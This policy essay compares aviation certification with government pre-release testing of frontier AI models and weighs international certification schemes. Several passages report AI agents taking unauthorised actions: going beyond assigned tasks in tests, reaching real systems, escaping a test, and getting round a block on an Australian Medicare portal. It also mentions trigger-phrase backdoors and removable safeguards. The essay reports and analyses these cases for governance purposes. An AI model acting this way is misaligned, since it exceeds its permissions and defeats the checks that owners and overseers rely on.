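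Some of the results favoured the Chinese companies. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most overtly malicious hacking requests. It did less well in other safety tests, answering more sensitive biology questions than the American models and never refusing to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when the request wasn't openly malicious. A tester that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably not have published such a mixed report.

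CAISI expresses a model's capability as a lag in months behind American models. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It estimates every θ and δ from the full set of results, then looks for the date when American models reached the same θ.

CAISI reports θ on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Based on these scores, if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released some eight months earlier.

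The eight-month figure is an average of very different results. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it solved an estimated 32 percent of tasks on a hacking benchmark, where GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performs as well as American models only about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one public science benchmark, so the two seem to disagree mostly about which tests to count. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its technical report, while CAISI says it committed in advance to its own set, which included tests that are not public.

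Private tests are useful because a model's training data may include the answers to a public benchmark. On a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Leaked answers could explain why the gap is much wider on the private test, but PortBench may just test skills that GLM-5.2 lacks. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because they can't see the questions.

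The safeguard tests also compared somewhat different things. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters the developer adds, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without such filters. It warns that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for assessing what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but less fair for judging how careful Z.ai is with its own customers.

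### The British comparison on hacking tasks

Britain has no major AI developer, so UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to want a particular result. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the most capable closed models. The paper estimates that recent open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

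The estimate is based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and another American model released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as a model five months older.

In the second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking when it was released, so V4 Pro's gap on this test was probably longer than the headline range suggests.

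UK AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated network also has no defenders. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so they may have slightly underestimated them. The institute says its results don't apply to other capabilities or predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps American models made in April 2026.

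UK AISI's result for GLM-5.2 is the closest thing to an independent replication of CAISI's work. Both institutes found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although they used different tasks. They work together, so they are not fully independent, but UK AISI had little to gain from confirming an American result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the private research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models.

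### British access to American models

UK AISI needs developers' consent to test closed American models before their release. It has voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised this reliance on consent in 2024 (Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*).

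Developers that cooperate can give the institute access it couldn't get otherwise. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with UK AISI and CAISI in 2025 to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. The developers have also provided versions of their models with some safeguards turned off, so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

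Even a good test covers only one version of a model. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release. In May 2026, it reported that it had since received a newer version, which did better and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

An adverse finding delays a release only if the developer chooses to wait. The British government said in 2023 that the institute would not label any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions (Out-Law News). According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the institute publishes only selected results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests.

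UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published its findings on 28 September 2026, after the model's release, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would do this. OpenAI may have seen the findings before they were published, but it did not need the institute's approval to release the model.

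Testing can also be dangerous. In late July, agents based on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model took 19 unauthorised actions during 122 of UK AISI's test runs, and some reached real systems. The institute found no resulting harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing afterwards but did not rule out a law.

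### How the United States interrupted British testing

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its new Mythos 5.1 model, though it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

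Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing them with partners. The concern is reasonable if a model is very good at hacking, but the policy also lets the United States decide when an ally can check an American product. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

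In October Narayan said the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He also said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 1 December the institute published results for another new OpenAI model in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed giving the institute unreleased models.

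COMAC cooperates with EASA because it needs its certificate to sell the C919 to European airlines. An American AI developer doesn't need UK AISI's approval to sell a model in Britain. The developer gets expert testing and some goodwill from cooperating, but loses little if it stops.

### Joint tests

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot released the model on 16 July but did not publish the weights until 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to selected hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

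In the joint assessment's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Moonshot had claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. The researcher Chris McGuire contrasted this claim with the assessment in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The assessment doesn't support Moonshot's claim for hacking, but it can't show whether the claim holds for other abilities.

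A wider network of government AI institutes has also run joint tests. The United States convened it in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a founding member. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, which used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Later exercises tested models in several languages and as agents. Scores in different languages are hard to compare because a translated question may be easier or harder than the original.

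Small differences in method can change a model's score even when the tests are in the same language. On the benchmark used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in CAISI's July report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. If two governments got different results for the same model, they would have to compare their prompts, software and computing budgets before either could accuse the other of bias.

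### What published weights show and what they leave hidden

The table compares several of these tests with EASA's review of the C919.

| Review | What the tester could examine | What it has published | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | The weights, on its own servers | A detailed report | None |
| UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight models, without using the developers' own services | A comparison limited to hacking | None |
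| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | The hosted model, before its weights were public | Preliminary results on hacking | None |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra | An unreleased model with some safeguards off | Selected results after release | None |
| EASA on the C919 | COMAC's evidence and EASA's own test flights | No detailed findings so far | Can withhold the certificate |

Open weights make it much easier to check a foreign model than a foreign aircraft. EASA needs COMAC to apply, share its safety analysis and provide prototypes. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and published its report 22 days after the model's release, without needing anything from Z.ai. Testing is also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one full run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

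Access to the weights also partly solves the problem of biased testers. If Chinese researchers think CAISI treated GLM-5.2 unfairly, they can run the same public benchmarks on the same weights. Outsiders can't check the C919 this way because the evidence belongs to COMAC and the CAAC.

A government that tests a model only after its weights are public cannot prevent their release. Regulators can ground an aircraft if they find a fault, but developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. UK AISI notes that users can also remove the model's safeguards, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about GLM-5.2. A criminal may therefore use a different version from the one a government tested.

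The weights also don't come with the training records, so a tester can't look up which documents the developer used, whether those documents included benchmark answers, or whether the developer saw dangerous behaviour during training and ignored it. A developer could even train a model to behave badly only when its input contains a particular phrase, and a tester who didn't know the phrase might never find out. It is as if COMAC gave every regulator a finished C919 without the engineering documents. Regulators could fly it as often as they liked, but they might still miss a fault like the 737 MAX's, which appeared only when a sensor failed.

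The weights also don't show how a company uses AI internally. The company may have a more capable model it hasn't released, or run agents with few restrictions. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, foreign governments could examine every model the developer had published and still not learn of the escape.

The United States can study China's leading open-weight models in detail, but China can't do the same with the best American models. It can test open-weight American models such as gpt-oss, and it may be able to use some closed models through public services, but their developers can block its access. In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, CAISI would have to ask them for access, as UK AISI does with American companies.

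## Whether mutual recognition could work for frontier AI

No government issues a type certificate for a frontier AI model, so other governments have nothing to recognise yet. Some researchers would like to change this because they worry about competitive erosion, in which developers weaken their safety work to keep up with rivals who save time or money by doing less. They point to aviation, where rival manufacturers have to meet much the same requirements.

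If every developer has to do the same safety work, the argument goes, none of them can gain by skipping it. This depends on four premises:

1. All competitors face the same written requirement.
2. Their regulators apply it equally strictly.
3. Others can check that they do.
4. Failing to meet it costs the developer something.

If all four premises are true, companies can't compete by doing less than the requirement, but the requirement itself can still be too weak.

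### The premises in aviation

The first premise is nearly true of airliners, since the American, European and Chinese standards share a structure and much of their text. The bigger differences arise because aircraft can be held to versions of the rules from different years. Boeing certified the 737 MAX by amending an old certificate, which let it keep some requirements from 1967. A rival with a new design could not have done this.

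The second premise is less certain. The FAA reportedly expected COMAC to meet the human-factors rule for flight decks, but Boeing never assessed the 737 MAX's MCAS software against that rule. No comparable lapse by the CAAC is publicly known, but outsiders know much less about its work than about the FAA's.

Regulators can check one another's work, but only slowly and partially. The FAA followed at most one in six of the C909's tests, and foreign regulators validated the Boeing 737 MAX without finding its flaw.

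How much a manufacturer loses when a regulator withholds approval depends on where it sells. Boeing could not make up for the grounding of the MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States alone, by selling it elsewhere. Waiting for EASA's approval has cost COMAC little, because Chinese airlines have ordered more C919s than it can soon build.

Airliners are very safe even though only the first premise comes close to holding everywhere, so the premises can't fully explain their safety. Crashes are public, and they frighten passengers and hurt sales, which gives manufacturers reasons to be careful that don't depend on any regulator.

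### The premises in AI

Mutual recognition depends on regulators having a common requirement, and for frontier AI they don't have one. China registers public chatbots mainly on the basis of their content, the EU requires developers to test for severe risks, and federal testing in the United States is voluntary. Unless regulators share a requirement, nobody can judge whether they apply it equally strictly.

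The third premise holds better for frontier AI. Foreign governments can test open-weight models freely, but they need the developer's consent to test unreleased models and may never learn how the developer uses AI internally.

A simple calculation illustrates the fourth premise. A developer can expect to lose by skipping a safety test if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is greater than the gain. Suppose skipping the test allows an earlier release worth €100 million (an invented figure) to a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for that company, €600 million, would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying in full was greater than one in six. California's maximum of $1 million would not deter it even if the fine were certain. Exclusion from a large market would be a much heavier penalty than either fine, which is why the best-known proposal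 for international certification relies on it.

### An early study of competition and safety

Competition doesn't always erode safety. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt, then a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how commercial aviation was adopting AI. According to the university's announcement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Aviation industry shows*, Hunt interviewed experts across the industry and found limited evidence of a "race to the bottom" on AI safety and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Claims about such races often lack empirical support, according to the announcement, and competition works differently from one industry to the next. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, presents the paper as a case study in adopting AI safety standards in a measured way, beginning with non-critical uses.

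Hunt's finding fits the four-premise argument, because aviation companies already had regulators who could refuse a certificate. Fear of crashes would explain the finding equally well, and a study of one industry can't separate the two explanations. Hunt also studied a heavily regulated industry that was adding AI to its products, which is a poor guide to AI companies that need nobody's permission to release a model. Even in aviation, Boeing's wish to spare airlines the cost of simulator training contributed to the secrecy about MCAS, though MCAS was not AI.

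The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) emphasises a different aviation practice, incident reporting. Anyone who works in aviation can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the combined reports for signs of trouble before an accident happens. Such reporting is useful even if regulators disagree about what makes a product safe.

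*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that where states have an incentive to undercut one another's rules, an international body may have to monitor whether they comply. The least intrusive method is self-reporting by states, and the most intrusive is inspecting large data centres. ICAO falls in between because it monitors how states regulate.

### A proposal to certify states instead of companies

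*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this middle course in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. Harack's slides on the proposal, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024), list a potential regulatory "race to the bottom" among the reasons for making AI governance international.

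The scheme would work as follows:

1. States with leading AI industries set up their own regulators, with licences for developers and liability for harm.
2. A group of states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major states could begin.
3. The organisation examines whether each state has written the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
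4. Member states ban imports of goods that were made with AI from uncertified states.
5. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states.

The standards could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for itself and one for each model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations. A data centre would need one if it had more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

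The proposal borrows heavily from aviation, as the table shows.

| Task | In aviation | In the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting minimum standards | ICAO | The new organisation, working with national regulators |
| Auditing states | ICAO, and the FAA for countries whose airlines fly to the United States | The new organisation |
| Examining companies and products | National regulators | National regulators, or the organisation if a state asks |
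| Penalising a state that falls short | Other states can bar its airlines | Members ban imports of its AI and may withhold chips |

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement is expensive, so each member would rather leave it to the others. If members had to keep the bans in their own laws to stay certified, enforcement would be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it.

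They cite a study of international treaties, which found that those with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. This gives the design some support, but states may add trade provisions mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

### How the scheme would have treated the CAAC

Aviation already has audits of this kind. The FAA checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Chinese airlines fly to the United States, so the CAAC evidently passes. This has not brought the C919 closer to American approval, because a regulator that oversees airlines well may not certify new airliners well.

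If an international body had certified states' oversight of aircraft design, it would probably have certified China, because the CAAC had adopted rules close to the American ones and could refuse a certificate. Member states would then have had no agreed reason to keep the C919 out. They could have added their own review, as Trager and colleagues would allow for AI, but that would have brought back the validation EASA is doing now.

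An auditor who looked beyond the written rules would have had a harder decision. COMAC and the CAAC both answer to China's cabinet, and the CAAC is not known to have rejected any evidence for the C919. If the auditor had failed China on these grounds, member states would have had to exclude every Chinese aircraft, including any that were safe. The auditor might well have preferred to pass China with a warning.

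The same audit might have been more useful with the FAA. An auditor could have noticed, without understanding MCAS, that the agency had too few people to supervise Boeing's delegated staff. But withdrawing certification from the United States would have shut Boeing out of member states' markets, so the auditor would have been under great pressure there too. A scheme with only two outcomes, pass and fail, is hard to use against a large state. The Financial Action Task Force, another of the proposal's models, audits states' defences against money laundering and has both a "grey" and a "black" list, which an AI organisation could copy.

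### Objections and replies

One objection is that inspectors could steal or leak technical secrets. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would inspect the leading developers and the international organisation would inspect only the regulators. This protects the secrets but leaves each state in charge of its own companies, and that conflict of interest is why outsiders wanted a check. Trager and colleagues themselves quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared its inspectors to a lift company's. He said that "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility" if a sign said that the owner of the house had done the inspection.

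States may also refuse to give up authority over a technology that affects their security. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an organisation of the same name, predicted that states would be reluctant at first and recommended that the organisation begin as a forum for policy debate. Trager and colleagues avoid some of the problem by leaving regulation to the states and excluding military AI.

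Excluding military AI creates a gap, because a state could be certified for its civilian oversight and still train a dangerous model under a military programme that no auditor sees. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but a fighter jet is easy to tell from an airliner, whereas an army and a bank can use the same AI model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that the rules for those fields are often unpublished.

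Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the scheme's governing board for states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also admit that if a key market left, others might follow. A scheme that began without China would avoid some of these disputes, but China could reasonably regard it as a trade bloc.

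*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a stricter alternative, in which AI hardware would report its use directly to an international agency whose members would agree on legal limits to computation. The third premise would then depend less on trust in national regulators. But states would have to accept foreign monitoring of their data centres, and the amount of computation is a weak indicator of whether a model within the limit is safe.

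### Standards that regulators have not settled

The FAA, EASA and the CAAC argue over how to apply rules that have existed for decades, while AI regulators still have to decide what a certificate would prove.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates the difficulty. A company can already be certified under it, but the standard covers the company's management system, including how it assesses risks, not the safety of a particular model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that certification doesn't create a presumption that the company's AI complies with the EU's AI Act. Only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal do that, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

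The administrative side of mutual recognition is further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades states on AI governance partly by whether their accreditation bodies have signed an international recognition arrangement. Such arrangements help countries trust one another's certifiers and laboratories, but they can't provide a test for loss of control if nobody has agreed on one.

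Governments do not even agree on which models need attention. Trager and colleagues propose requiring licences from 10²⁴ training calculations, though they expect the figure to change. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and China's draft export controls use 10²⁶ as one of three conditions. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. At that figure, the model would need a licence under the licensing proposal but be just below the EU's threshold and far below China's. The estimate is uncertain enough that the model could be above the EU's threshold.

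### Three to six years and seven weeks

In April 2025 EASA expected to need another three to six years to validate the C919. The leading AI model changes much faster than that. Epoch AI's capability index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led the index in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, between 22 and 45 models would take the lead in the time EASA expected to need.

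Even a review without technical work would be slow by this measure. The FAA and the CAAC allow 35 working days for a streamlined validation, which is also seven weeks.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and people go on using a model long after it loses the lead. EASA's estimate is for a first validation of an unfamiliar manufacturer's aircraft. Testing an AI model is also much faster than flight-testing an airliner, and CAISI took about three weeks to test GLM-5.2. A regulator could test a model within seven weeks, but it could not also settle a certification basis, argue with the developer over methods and wait for missing evidence, which take up most of an aircraft validation.

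Updates would add to regulators' work because an AI developer, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, can change its product overnight by retraining the model or rewriting the instructions it runs under. They would have to decide which changes are significant enough to require a new test, with little experience to guide them.

This is a good argument for certifying something that changes more slowly than a model. The EU's approval of manufacturers' design organisations is one precedent, and Trager and colleagues go further and propose certifying the regulator. But a foreign buyer would learn even less about a particular model from a certificate for the regulator than from one for the company.

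### Borders, copied weights and large home markets

A country can easily keep out an airliner it has not approved, because the plane is large, has a serial number, and needs an airport. A foreign AI model is harder to keep out, because it may reach users through a website, and once its weights are public, anyone can copy them. The proposal's import ban also covers goods made with the help of uncertified AI, but customs officers can't tell whether the engineers who wrote a car's software used an uncertified model.

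Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. They mention existing techniques for marking digital assets and detecting tampering. Such marks could help honest companies prove where their AI came from, but a company that wants to hide its model's origin has no reason to keep them.

Freely available open-weight models also make exclusion less harmful. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An uncertified country that lost access to closed American models could still use models not far behind them. It would be worse off in areas where the gap is wider, but probably not enough to make it rewrite its laws.

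A large home market also protects AI developers from exclusion abroad, as it has protected COMAC. A Chinese developer has hundreds of millions of potential users at home. The United States has even less to fear from exclusion. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, so a bloc that banned American AI would mainly hurt its own companies. Trade bans would work best on small countries that import their AI, but developers train the most dangerous models elsewhere.

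Withholding inputs puts more pressure on a manufacturer than banning its products, as the C919's engine shortage showed. Certifying states could put similar pressure on an AI developer by withholding advanced chips.

But the United States already restricts chip exports to China for reasons unrelated to safety certification. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips. If China reformed its oversight, passed the audit and still could not buy the chips, it would have gained little. The promise of chips would be credible only if the United States gave up some of its freedom to use them as leverage in other disputes, and its conduct over aircraft parts suggests it would not do so easily.

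### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

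Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government checked three other public websites that OpenAI's models had used and found nothing unusual. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Australia had not approved or imported the agent. According to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, the agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation. An import ban would have made no difference, since OpenAI wasn't selling anything. An uncertified airliner, by contrast, can't enter a country's airspace unnoticed. Of the measures in Trager and colleagues' scheme, licensing developers in their home country might have helped, but Australia would then have depended entirely on how well the United States supervised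 OpenAI's tests.

Australia also learned of the incident late. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal by writing to an e-mail address for the general public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

OpenAI may not have known for all of that time. It began reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack in July, and found the case during that review. The Australian government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that e-mails and text messages show delays in Canberra. The government told the public on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's notice.

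In aviation, the state of design has to tell the states of registry what it has decided about a fault. Governments have no equivalent duty to each other for AI. Australia was notified by the company, even though it belonged to the international network of AI institutes that the United States convened in 2024. A duty to report such incidents promptly to the affected state would have helped Australia more than a certificate, and governments could agree on that duty without first agreeing on how to test a model.

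### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China have also begun with incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

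The two governments did not adopt quite the same language. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording but itself continued to write of artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information each side would share.

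Experts differ on what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

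Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on. The American government might have been in that position in June if OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done. The channel could also fail if a government knew of an incident but kept quiet to protect a leading company or a military secret.

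On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel for warning each other. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. At that point, neither government had offered to rely on the other's tests.

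Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, but he saw value in talks that helped both governments understand the risks. Comparing test methods could be a first step towards recognition, much as the FAA's observation of the CAAC was, but it would be a small one. The FAA and the CAAC took twelve years to get from their governments' 2005 agreement to working procedures, even though their rules were nearly the same at the start.
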